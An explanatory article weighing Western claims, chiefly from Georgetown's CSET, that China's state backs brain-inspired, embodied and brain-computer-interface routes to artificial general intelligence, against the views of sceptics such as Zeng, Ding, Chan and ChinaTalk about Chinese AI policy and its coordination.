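# Western claims that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence through brain-inspired, embodied and brain-computer research

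## What is claimed, who claims it, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies in the United States and China pursue it mainly through large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. Since 2020, a small team of analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has argued that the Chinese state also backs other routes to AGI, which US companies neglect: AI that imitates the brain, AI that learns by acting through a robot or other body, and devices that connect brains to computers. The team warns that the United States may be slow to find a substitute if LLMs stall short of general intelligence.

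Many other observers of China think this misjudges what Beijing wants. The commentary in *PLA Daily Translation*, an English version of a Chinese military newspaper's article on AGI and warfare, reports that the prevailing expert view is that China is not pursuing AGI. AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, describes Chinese policymakers as far more concerned with near-term diffusion, the spread of working AI through the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading. The dispute is mostly about what the Chinese research is for and who, if anyone, directs it.

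### Three claims

The research claim is that Chinese scientists work on non-mainstream approaches that could lead to AGI. The funding claim is that Chinese state bodies pay for this work because they see it as a route to AGI. The strategy claim is that China's central leadership coordinates the work as a plan to reach AGI first. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs a different kind of evidence.

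Scientific papers provide evidence about the research claim. In 2023 CSET gathered 850 papers by scientists at Chinese institutions, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on topics that its experts judged to be precursors of AGI. It concluded that China's professed interest in general AI is genuine. If the selection is sound, the papers show that people in China do this research. But readers can seldom tell from a paper why someone funded the work. A laboratory that models memory in networks of neurons may want to treat dementia or design a chip that uses less power.

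The funding claim requires evidence of a funder and a motive. The funder is often easy to find. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, describe a code, F0607, that China's main science funder introduced in 2018 for AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience, with subcodes for brain-like computing and brain-computer interfaces. But they could not total the money, and they thought many projects under the code were better described as traditional AI. Motive is harder to establish. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentions a sluggish economy and an ageing population as well as the competition for AGI. An official worried about the economy and the ageing population would have reason to fund the same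 robots without any interest in AGI.

The claim that China has a strategy for AGI requires that the central government has decided to pursue it and has some way to make ministries, cities and laboratories act together on that decision. A dozen agencies could each fund AGI research for their own reasons, and that would not be a strategy. Some evidence points away from coordination. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Beijing is paying more attention to the problems of uncoordinated AI development across regions.

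Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, write that China is pursuing an advantage through "a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modeling human cognition". "China" in such a sentence can mean a professor, a grant officer or the Politburo, so it is easy to confuse a claim about one with a claim about another, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

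The reports also define general AI differently. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues reject the comparison with humans and define general AI as any broadly capable system that works autonomously in new circumstances. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) requires it to replicate or exceed most human cognitive skills. Later that year CSET, replying to op-eds by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan, defined AGI as a hypothetical state in which AI exceeds human skills in all domains. The research claim is close to trivial under the 2022 definition, because much ordinary machine learning aims at broader capability. It is much bolder under the last definition, and few papers could support it directly.

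### The routes

Hannas and colleagues divided the term "brain-inspired" (类脑) into three levels in their 2020 report because almost any AI can fit it. The most basic level covers all AI, including LLMs, since artificial neural networks took their units and weighted connections from biology. In "weak" brain-inspired AI, researchers try to reproduce an ability, such as intuitive reasoning or recall by association, whether or not the algorithm resembles anything in a brain. In "strong" brain-inspired AI, they start from the mechanism, writing mathematical descriptions of what neurons do and running them on a computer to see whether the behaviour follows. "Strong" here refers to the closeness of the imitation and is unrelated to "strong AI", an older name for machines with human-level intelligence.

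A typical tool at the strong level is the spiking neural network, whose units send separate pulses, as neurons do, so that the timing of a pulse carries information. Researchers often pair it with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the brain's architecture. Proponents argue that a human brain runs on about 25 watts, learns from few examples and can take up a new task without forgetting an old one, while the standard networks of 2020 were narrow, expensive to train and prone to forgetting. (Today's LLMs are much less narrow.) They expect that a machine built on the brain's principles would share its generality, but nobody knows which of the brain's many details matter. The 2020 report predicted slow, piecemeal progress and found no sign that an AGI breakthrough was imminent.

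CSET later adopted a broader label, "cognitive AI", for work that aims at human abilities with or without help from neuroscience. A note in its 2023 study gives LLMs as an example. The 2020 report was mainly about the strong level, but the 2023 collection also included papers on imitating an ability while ignoring the biology, so the number of papers in it does not show how many Chinese laboratories are modelling neurons.

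Brain mapping, or connectomics, charts the connections among neurons and brain regions. It contributes to AGI indirectly, by supplying the facts that strong brain-inspired AI needs. In its most ambitious form, whole-brain emulation, researchers would copy an entire brain into software and expect the copy to be intelligent. Mapping is still very far from that goal for humans. For years the only complete map was that of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons; a human brain has about 86 billion. Even a complete map would not be enough, because wiring limits what a brain can compute but does not determine what it does.

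Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) let a brain and a computer communicate directly, without speech, touch or the other senses (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*). Some only read brain signals, while others also send signals back. Electrodes on the scalp are safe but give a slow and ambiguous signal. Electrodes inside the skull give a better one but risk infection and scarring. BCI research has mostly been medical, aimed above all at restoring lost movement and sensation. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues listed BCIs as one of five theoretical paths to general intelligence, on the idea that a person and a machine joined closely enough might together achieve what neither could alone. This would be an unusual form of AGI, since a human would supply part of the intelligence.

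Medical and AI research also share a source of funding. Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* identifies the China Brain Project, a national programme begun in 2016, as the most comprehensive state-backed funder of BCI research. The project's official design puts the study of cognition at the centre, with brain disease as one "wing" and brain-inspired computing and brain-computer intelligence as the other. A grant from the project is therefore weak evidence of motive unless one knows what it paid for.

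Embodied AI (具身) learns and acts through a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind it. An LLM learns from descriptions of the world, which are second-hand and sometimes wrong. An embodied system acts, perceives the result and corrects itself, drawing on an endless supply of new data from the world. The paper's example is a car factory where mobile robots switch from building a sports car to a light truck, adapt to changes on the line, pool what they have learned and improve as they work. Proponents expect such systems to make fewer things up and to acquire social and emotional intelligence from contact with people that they could not learn from text.

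Whether embodied AI leads to AGI depends on the disputed premise that general intelligence needs a body, or at least develops more easily with one. If the premise is false, embodied AI is still a useful branch of robotics. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the Chinese work may simply produce better robots.

### The analysts

Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service set up CSET in January 2019 to study the security effects of emerging technologies. The reports at issue come from one group within it. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was previously the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which uses publicly available material. His biography on CSET's website also lists a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics, early work as a cryptanalyst and a book on Chinese industrial espionage. Huey-Meei Chang,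 CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology, has written or edited most of this work with him. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a professor of neuroscience at Georgetown University Medical Center, joined them for several reports, and Daniel Chou is the team's data scientist. Others have contributed to single studies, such as Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the one about embodied AI.

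They have a great advantage in being able to read Chinese sources in bulk, which few participants in the American debate can do. They also have a policy goal. Their reports repeatedly recommend that the United States create a permanent body to monitor foreign science from open sources, which Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, call their "standing plea". A large Chinese programme that Washington has overlooked would be a strong argument for such a body. This is a reason to check the steps that lead to their finding, though it does not make the finding wrong.

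### The Chinese institutions

Four bodies recur throughout the dispute:

- The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), founded in Beijing in 1956, does brain-inspired research and also develops a large multimodal model, Zidong Taichu.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which dates from 2018, built the large model Wudao 2.0 and has a stake in brain emulation; its founder is the computer scientist Huang Tiejun.
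- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), established in 2020 under the science ministry and the city of Beijing, has as its director Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who holds that enlarging LLMs cannot produce general AI.
- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of scientific research and the owner of the F0607 code.

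CASIA and BAAI work on both LLMs and the alternatives, so a paper's affiliation with either institute doesn't show which approach it takes. BIGAI is the clearest dissenter from the LLM approach. Hannas and colleagues regard two groups as the largest state-funded blocs of AGI research in China: CASIA with its affiliated university, and BIGAI with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

### The ladder of official documents

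The documents that express official support for these institutions vary widely in authority. The Communist Party sets the direction, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns it into national plans, and at lower levels, ministries, funders and local governments write their own documents. The examples in the table come from the 2020 report and the policy timeline in *China's Embodied AI*.

| Level | Issuing body | Example |
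|---|---|---|
| Party | Central Committee | The October 2025 plenum named embodied AI and BCIs among technologies for faster development |
| Central government | State Council | A July 2016 science plan made brain science and brain-inspired research a major project |
| Central government | Premier | The March 2025 Government Work Report named embodied AI for the first time |
| Ministry | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A November 2023 guiding opinion covered humanoid robots |
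| Funding call | NSFC | Guidelines of January 2025 invited work on how embodied agents make decisions |
| City | Beijing | Measures of May 2023 on general AI listed embodied and brain-like intelligence under "new paths" |
| District | Haidian, in Beijing | A three-year plan of April 2024 promoted embodied AI research |

Policy documents lower in the hierarchy carry less authority but more detail. A Party communiqué may give a technology two or three words, while Beijing's city plan of February 2025 sets targets of more than 100 key technologies, some 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Funding calls are the most useful documents for assessing the funding claim, because in them a state body describes the research it is prepared to pay for.

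As Hannas and colleagues summarise them, the 2025 plenum and the premier's report mention embodied AI without tying it to AGI. The explicit ties in their timeline appear in lower-level documents, namely Beijing's 2023 measures, a list of "AGI innovation tasks" from a Shanghai city commission, and a guide from the national standards library that grades embodied systems in stages, with AGI as the last.

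Policy ideas pass from China's central government to provinces and cities, and also from them to the centre. After the premier's 2025 report, Chinese media counted about ten provinces and municipalities that included embodied AI or robots in their own work reports, which looks like instruction from the central government. Yet the city of Beijing had promoted embodied AI almost two years before the premier mentioned it. Hannas and colleagues also suspect that a 2015 Beijing city plan was the model for the national brain project's design, and national programmes often begin as local demonstrations. A city plan can therefore be a response to a central order, a bid for central money or an experiment that the central government may later adopt. The wording is often the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as budgets and reporting lines.

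## The case that China has a state-backed effort to reach AGI by several routes

The CSET analysts point out that Chinese official texts name general AI as a goal, that leading scientists say they are working towards it, that these scientists' papers cover the topics one would expect, and that state bodies pay for the work. They conclude that the effort is real and that the United States should watch it. They have argued this way since 2020, though they now draw a considerably stronger conclusion. Some steps in the argument have much better support than others.

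### From official texts to state money

The central text is the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017 to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Hannas and Chang counted the word "brain" 27 times in the plan and found brain-related research in two of its eight categories of basic theory, one on hybrids of human and machine intelligence and the other on brain-like computing. By their account, a 2006 State Council science plan ranked brain science and cognition among its top priorities nine years before AI first appeared in a government notice.

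The State Council also wrote of a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and Chang connect the phrase with a scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a country with an early lead uses AI to build better AI until nobody can catch up. This is their interpretation, and a government may want to be early in AI for the same reasons it wants to be early in batteries.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues cited three pieces of evidence for the leadership's views: a May 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping praised brain mapping, a 2018 Politburo study session on AI, and a list on CASIA's website of 13 occasions on which Xi had spoken in favour of AI. Xi said that brain mapping would help treat brain disease and develop "intelligent technology". He clearly supports brain science and AI, but he does not mention general AI in the passages they quote.

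The scientists are more explicit. Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, described AI that evolves on its own as a bridge from weak to general AI. Shi Luping, whose group at Tsinghua University built the brain-inspired Tianjic chip, said that now was the best time to develop general AI because engineers could make artificial neurons that use as little energy as real ones. At a 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, Huang Tiejun of BAAI argued that superintelligence will come sooner or later and that human evolution is too slow to wait for, though he added that his colleagues there saw the matter differently. In the CSET team's 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers, 74 per cent expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI. Among specialists in brain-inspired AI the figure was 83 per cent, though they tended to think AGI was more than ten years away.

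Statements like these are good evidence of what people believe, or at least of what they choose to say in public, but weaker evidence of what happens in the laboratory, so the analysts then collected research papers.

In August 2017, a month after the plan came out, the NSFC invited proposals for 25 AI projects, most of which Hannas and Chang judged to be related to the brain. From incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues counted 118 small grants in 2018 and 2019 for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and BCIs, worth about $13.7 million in all. They left out two unusually large grants, worth $13 million together, to professors at a university in Wuhan for imaging the connections in brains. Local governments fund larger projects, such as a brain-intelligence park that opened under the city of Shanghai in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion.

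The best evidence of motive is BIGAI, since motive can't be inferred from these sums alone. Its state founders put general AI in its name and planned a staff of a thousand researchers, and its director, Zhu Songchun, wants to find a "grand unified theory" of intelligence. The claim that the state funds work toward AGI therefore holds for at least one institution.

### How the conclusion grew

Hannas and colleagues first made a modest version of this case in September 2020. They wrote that China had been trying since 2016 to "merge" artificial and human intelligence. They meant this partly as a figure of speech, for AI that works better with people, and partly literally, for a future in which brains and machines operate alike and connect directly. They judged the effort genuine but not unique to China, although China had some advantages, such as the world's largest supply of laboratory primates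 and a more permissive attitude to experiments. They mentioned AGI only as something that some Chinese scientists expected one day, with no breakthrough in sight. The 2020 report thus makes the research claim and documents state support for brain-related AI, but it does not make the funding claim, that the state pays for this work in order to get AGI.

A year later, in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University, Hannas and Chang wrote of a "top-down program" that the Western discussion of Chinese AI had missed entirely. This is close to the strategy claim, since a top-down programme needs someone to direct it, but the programme's aim is to merge AI with the human mind, and AGI is only a possible result. Hannas and Chang were wary about AGI itself. They headed that part of the article "The Chimera of AGI", warned against letting hype become a basis for fear, and remarked that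 AI research anywhere naturally moves towards more general systems. They thought brain-inspired work was unlikely to bring China to AGI within five years, though AGI in some form seemed possible to them by the end of the decade. Their more immediate worry was a close coupling of people and machines, which could change human life even without AGI.

Several of China's leading scientists complain that the country is weak in basic AI theory. Hannas and Chang call such complaints "valid but vacuous" because, they argue, theory spreads freely across borders and China is very good at using other people's discoveries. If so, a lack of original ideas would not hold China back for long, but it would make the country a less likely source of a surprise breakthrough by an unfamiliar route.

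In July 2022, Hannas and colleagues widened their scope to every route to broadly capable AI, including ordinary machine learning. They drew up three lists of ten organisations each: one for mainstream methods, one for brain-inspired research, and one for BCIs and brain-like chips. CASIA appears twice, and a year later the team itself spoke of 20 organisations. They chose the entries by reputation, publications and stated intentions on Chinese websites they considered reliable. The mainstream list consists largely of companies, some with bold plans. Huawei's five-year investment plan, for example, assumed general AI by 2030 and self-improving superintelligence after that. All three lists are headed "pursuing general AI", but other entries fit that description less well. One is a centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai that was meant to treat depression and similar illnesses with BCIs.

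The practical purpose of the 2022 report was a warning system, which its authors call a watchboard. They gave ten reasons for building one. Some are about Chinese power, but one is the wish to avoid a needless panic like the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. To feed the system they compiled three lists:

- general signs, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, researchers who disappear from view and an increase in the breeding of primates;
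- research topics, such as whole-brain emulation and quantum computing to speed up machine learning;
- search terms in Chinese and English, from "common sense" to "singularity".

Hannas and colleagues admit that no ready-made indicators for general AI exist, because nobody agrees on the goal and nobody has reached it before. The potential signs they list include "investment decisions", "hardware advances (in general)" and AI safety research, all of which would appear in any country with a large AI industry. An analyst could use their lists to decide where to look, but not to establish that an AGI programme exists.

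The AI researcher Hugo de Garis ran an "artificial brain" project at Xiamen University from 2008 to 2011, and a later survey of the world's AGI projects dropped the university from its list. Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021. They found a new AI institute, a professor who thought that solving catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones) was the key to AGI, 93 papers written jointly with Tencent, and a visiting post for Ben Goertzel, a prominent advocate of AGI. They did not find an active AGI programme, but they called this "likely a distinction without a difference", since the university was moving back towards AGI research "if it ever left it". If they would have reached the same conclusion with or without a programme, the search could not have counted against the thesis, so it does little to support it.

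The 2022 report concludes from its claims about research and funding that China is "vigorously pursuing" general AI with state backing. But it considers it unproductive to ask who would get to AGI first.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* followed in July 2023 and supported the research claim with data. It found 17 of the 20 organisations among the affiliations in the 850 papers it analysed, and judged China's claims to be working towards AGI "genuine". It also acknowledged that its data were limited. Countries do not publish all their strategic research, so the papers may not show the whole effort. The team had no access to the full texts of Chinese theses and dissertations, and the choice of papers depended on expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce. The paper also cautioned that modelling human cognition may be neither the quickest nor the likeliest way to AGI.

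Most of the gaps they name would mean the real effort is larger than the papers suggest. They do not mention that scientists may label ordinary work AGI because it sounds important or pleases a funder, which would make the effort look larger than it is.

CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”*, a short companion to the study, makes stronger claims than the study itself. It says the papers validate the view that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", and that the scholars are "working under a mandate" to achieve a first-mover advantage. These are claims about funding and strategy, and the evidence for a mandate has to come from whoever issued it. Anyone who read only the summary would take away a stronger thesis than the papers can support.

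By 2025 the analysts had come to see AGI development as a race. In January Hannas and colleagues described general AI as China's "state-sponsored goal" and suggested that the country's wider choice of research directions might give it an advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released its R1 model, which many people saw as China's first real breakthrough at the frontier. In May Hannas and colleagues took DeepSeek's success as "confirmation" that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI. They wrote that DeepSeek shares this goal with other companies, institutes and the national government. Even if the government wants AGI and is racing for it, the claim that it has a strategy still needs evidence of coordination, which the team looked for in Wuhan. However, DeepSeek is awkward evidence for any of this, because it is a private company that builds LLMs and has its own ambitions.

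The analysts have since defended the thesis against people who think China is not focused on AGI. Schmidt and Shanahan praised China for spreading practical AI through society while American companies chased AGI. CSET agreed that the American focus on LLMs was too narrow, but replied that China had by no means played down its own state-sponsored work on AGI. The idea of merging brains with computers also persists. The Washington Times (2025) described a presentation by Georgetown experts to senior US officials on Chinese BCIs, which link brains directly to computers, and quoted Hannas on how China is challenging the conventional wisdom about how to reach AGI.

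### Why the analysts think it matters

Hannas and colleagues call American AI a monoculture, likening it to a farm or region that grows a single crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In their view, companies have put so much money and talent into LLMs that there may be little else to fall back on if these models stop short of general intelligence. They quote the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, who said that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and they argue that commercial interests have already made it harder for American universities to pursue anything else. They recommend that the US government pay for a range of approaches.

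This is an argument for insurance. It requires only that LLMs might fail and that a country cannot build up a neglected field quickly, so it can hold even if brain-inspired AI probably won't work. The United States would run the same risk without a rival, and China enters the argument as a competitor that already has the insurance. The value of that insurance depends on the chance that LLMs stall, which looks smaller now than it did when the argument was made, based on the models of 2024.

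They cite solar panels as an example of what state support can do. Early this century the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels and invested in the industry. The panels improved, costs fell as production grew, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's supply. They write that a decision to invest strategically in other routes to general AI "may repeat this success". They add, with thanks to John Chen of the RAND Corporation, that a patient, state-directed approach may do better than companies seeking quick profits, all else being equal.

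The comparison describes what might follow from such a decision, but it is not evidence that Beijing has made one. Another important difference is that solar panels already worked when China backed them, whereas nobody has a brain-inspired general AI. Subsidies and big factories are good at making a working technology better and cheaper. A closer precedent would be a case in which the Chinese state paid for several unproven lines of science over many years and one of them succeeded.

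The analysts' remaining argument, about political control, is the only one that explains why China's government in particular might prefer an alternative to LLMs. An LLM is a black box that makes things up and is hard to censor from above. Zhu Songchun proposes a different kind of machine. In his view, a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones it sets itself, and must be driven by values rather than by data, as today's models are. Values would give it a reason to explore and learn, and would also make it trustworthy, because trust between people ultimately depends on shared values. BIGAI's test for general AI therefore covers five levels of value, from basic ones about the self to those of the group, along with vision, language, movement and learning.

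Hannas and colleagues then ask whose values these would be. If they are the Party's, China gets a general AI that stays within comfortable bounds and reinforces the state's ideology, "potentially forever". Hannas had already told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the team's greatest concern was a ruling elite that uses AI to perpetuate itself in the name of safety and socialist values.

The analysts themselves draw the link between Zhu and the Party. In the passages they quote, Zhu speaks of human values, the national economy and people's livelihood. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a translated article about an interview with him from January 2025, shows him still urging China's AI industry to leave the American course of ever more data and computing power and to explore several paths at once. State support for BIGAI shows that some officials take him seriously.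 But if China already had the diverse strategy that Hannas and colleagues describe, Zhu, its best-known advocate, would have had less need to ask for it.

### Johnson's argument from central planning

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Matthew Johnson wrote the article for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, a few weeks after the State Council published its opinions on "AI+", a programme for using AI across the economy and government. He argues that the Party treats applying AI and pursuing AGI as pillars of a single strategy, whereas many commentators took the programme as a sign that Beijing cares about applications and has little interest in AGI. In his account, wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs at the frontier free China from foreign technology and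 open the way to AGI.

Johnson supports this with a sequence of events. At the 2018 Politburo session, Xi told scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. Local governments then experimented. Beijing helped to found BIGAI in 2020 and issued its measures on general AI in 2023. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for applications of general AI, which drew more than 120 companies and 300 project teams respectively. In April 2025 Shanghai named several subfields of AGI for support, and Xi urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. The industry ministry held a meeting on large models in manufacturing in June, and the AI+ opinions of August set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He thinks these events show an implicit goal becoming explicit. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and firms such as Alibaba are expected to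 turn breakthroughs into products.

Brain science has little place in Johnson's account, appearing only as one item beside embodied AI in the Beijing and Shanghai documents. He describes China pursuing AGI through large models and agents, the same technology that American companies use. If he is right, China's main bet on AGI is the one that Hannas and colleagues fear the United States has made, and the contrast behind the monoculture argument is much weaker. His account would also weaken the idea that Beijing finds LLMs too hard to control, since the plans he describes would build them into industry, public administration and security.

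Johnson makes the strategy claim more plainly than the CSET team ever has, calling the pursuit of AGI a "top-priority project" in an increasingly centralised planning system. But much of his case depends on texts that do not mention AGI. He writes that Xi's 2018 directives "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and that the April 2025 session amounted to a "tacit endorsement". The passages he quotes from the AI+ opinions concern foundation models, agents and companies organised around AI, and he calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent". He also contradicts himself about the 2017 plan, quoting a line from it that contains the Chinese term for general AI and then saying that national policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Most of the documents in his sequence that use it openly are local.

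His answer to the commentators is sounder than his larger thesis. A government can put applications first and still want AGI, so the AI+ programme does not show whether Beijing wants it.

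## The case that there is no such coordinated drive, and the views in between

Most of the specialists who doubt that Beijing is driving towards AGI were not responding to CSET. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in 2018, before CSET existed, that Chinese AI policy has no single direction because too many interests compete over it. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, disputed that Chinese AI is a campaign run from the top, and cited Hannas and Chang only on China's use of foreign technology. The critics of 2025 and 2026 were mostly responding to American companies and politicians who speak of a "race to AGI", usually meaning a race to build more powerful LLMs.

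None of these critics responds to CSET's reports, and CSET's reply addresses Schmidt and Shanahan, so the two sides have hardly argued with each other. The critics' evidence still matters for the strategy claim, but much less for the research claim, which none of them denies.

### Provinces and ministries with plans of their own

Zeng argues that when the State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017, Beijing was adopting a movement that had begun in the provinces. The earliest provincial AI plans date from 2009, and 14 provinces published 20 plans in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued more after the national plan, as one province after another announced an AI policy. Zeng found that many of these policies, which seemed to follow central orders, were old plans under a new label, which allowed a province to claim central support for what it was already doing.

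The provinces' targets are even harder to reconcile with central direction. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Zeng added up the targets of the 11 provinces that had published one and got 344 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national goal. A widely cited estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Such targets could easily come from provinces competing for the same companies, engineers and investors, but not from a planner dividing up a national target.

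Companies also had reasons to exaggerate. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that 90 per cent or more of China's AI companies were fake and used the AI label to obtain subsidies. The figure is hard to believe, but the incentive is real, and it applies to laboratories too, since a professor can describe ordinary AI as general AI to win a grant.

The central government was also divided. Zeng, drawing on Ding's 2018 report, describes four agencies fighting for control of AI policy: the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The 2017 plan set up an implementation office inside the science ministry, and one observer saw the whole plan as that ministry's attempt to assert itself.

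In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* five years after his report, Ding still saw tension between central control and other interests. The government had just given the science ministry a larger role in setting policy but taken away its management of large research grants. Ding thought this might return some power over grants to scientists. If it did, grants for brain-inspired AI may now be better evidence of what scientists want to study than of what officials hope to get.

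Ding's estimates of Chinese capability in the same interview are out of date. In June 2023 he put Chinese language models one and a half to two years behind American ones and thought that Chinese companies could not benefit from open-source development. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that the gap was several months or more, and that Chinese models had passed American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Ding had explained the lag partly by the pressure on Chinese laboratories to make money. DeepSeek did not face that pressure because its parent company funded it entirely. None of this weakens his argument about fragmentation, since a country can build good models without coordination.

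Fragmentation also persists. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest five-year plan describes scattered data centres competing for the same limited supply of AI chips.

Zeng's case is limited because its evidence concerns industrial policy, such as tax breaks, business parks and conferences with famous guests, and provinces run much of that policy. Basic research gets much of its money from national bodies such as the NSFC. A few officials in Beijing could therefore steer the science while provinces competed for robot factories, and Zeng's figures would be the same.

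Zeng also thought that Western analysts vastly exaggerated Beijing's capacity to unite the country behind one objective. That now looks wrong in at least one field, semiconductors. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in chips. Huawei coordinates the chip factories and equipment makers, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against American export controls. The government can evidently coordinate an industry when it thinks the need is great enough. An AGI programme run in the same way should have a lead organisation, known bottlenecks and targets that outsiders can check, so analysts can look for these signs.

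### What Beijing wants from AI

A well-coordinated government may still be pursuing something other than AGI. AEI infers the leadership's priorities from the Politburo study session of April 2025, where the official headline called for an "application-oriented approach" and Xi emphasized China's data, complete industrial system and huge market. AEI also cites a report on the annual meetings of China's legislature, according to which some delegates supported an AGI moonshot in 2023, but by 2024 most regarded AGI as remote from the country's economic problems. Johnson interpreted the same Politburo session as tacit approval of AGI. Each side can quote Xi, who spoke of both basic theory and applications.

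Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. These advisers see current AI as a promising but probably insufficient step towards AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that the top leaders have not made AGI a national target and may not want it in the form American companies describe.

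This damages CSET's case less than it seems to. An adviser who expects LLMs to fall short has a reason to recommend other routes to AGI, as Zhu Songchun does, but might instead conclude that AGI can wait and that the money should go to factories and hospitals. Advisers' views of LLMs therefore don't show which of these they recommend.

Kyle Chan puts the most developed version of the priorities argument in his newsletter, *High Capacity*. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, begins with a puzzle. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all say openly that they want AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects to go on from there to a superintelligence that improves itself. Why does the government not share their excitement? Chan gives three reasons:

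- Chinese officials and experts are unsure how fast AI will advance and whether present methods can reach AGI.
- They do not assume that the first country to get there wins everything.
- They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which a country profits from by using it widely.

The belief that China can catch up is the hardest to reconcile with the strategy claim. Hannas and Chang emphasised the State Council's phrase "first-mover advantage", but a government that trusts its engineers to overtake the leader later has little reason to plan to arrive first. However, Chan's evidence that the government holds this belief is thin, because he quotes two conference speakers who don't speak for it. One is Yang Qiang, and the other is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said that Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes surpass a technique once somebody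 has proved it.

Chan's conclusion also became stronger between February, when he wrote that policymakers did not seem focused on AGI, and April, when he told Congress that their goal was "not to achieve AGI". Between the two statements, the Chinese government published a five-year plan in which it promised to explore paths to AGI. The evidence supports the February wording better, because it is good evidence that AGI is not the main aim of Chinese AI policy but does little to show that AGI is not an aim at all.

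Ding's work adds a reason why China might put diffusion first. In 2023 he rated the country as middling at spreading technology through its economy, well below its standing in research. As a rough measure of how many ordinary AI engineers a country can train, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. China had about 100, compared with about 400 in the United States. A government with that weakness would have good reason to push adoption hard, whatever it thought about AGI.

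### The missing crash programme

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Skeptic's strongest arguments are about money and chips. China's much-publicised AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million across dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The AGI projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

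The Believer responds by citing a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, launched with every major ministry present. The Skeptic replies that this averages $28 billion a year, compared with an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, the American data-centre project. The Skeptic adds that the Chinese money also has to cover robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that risk-averse state banks will distribute it.

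They then argue about why China has no giant clusters. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them, and that no one in China believes in AGI strongly enough to gather them in one place. This is the weakest step in the sceptical case, because a country without the resources to pursue AGI at full speed looks much like one that does not want to. Chan, who shares the Skeptic's general view, told Congress that shortages of computing power and capital had helped to push China towards efficiency and applications.

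ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic has the stronger argument. It finds no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and it calls the Chinese scene a "patchwork" of ambitious founders, practical officials and wavering investors. It warns that this assessment applied only to the time of writing, and that a sudden concentration of resources would change it.

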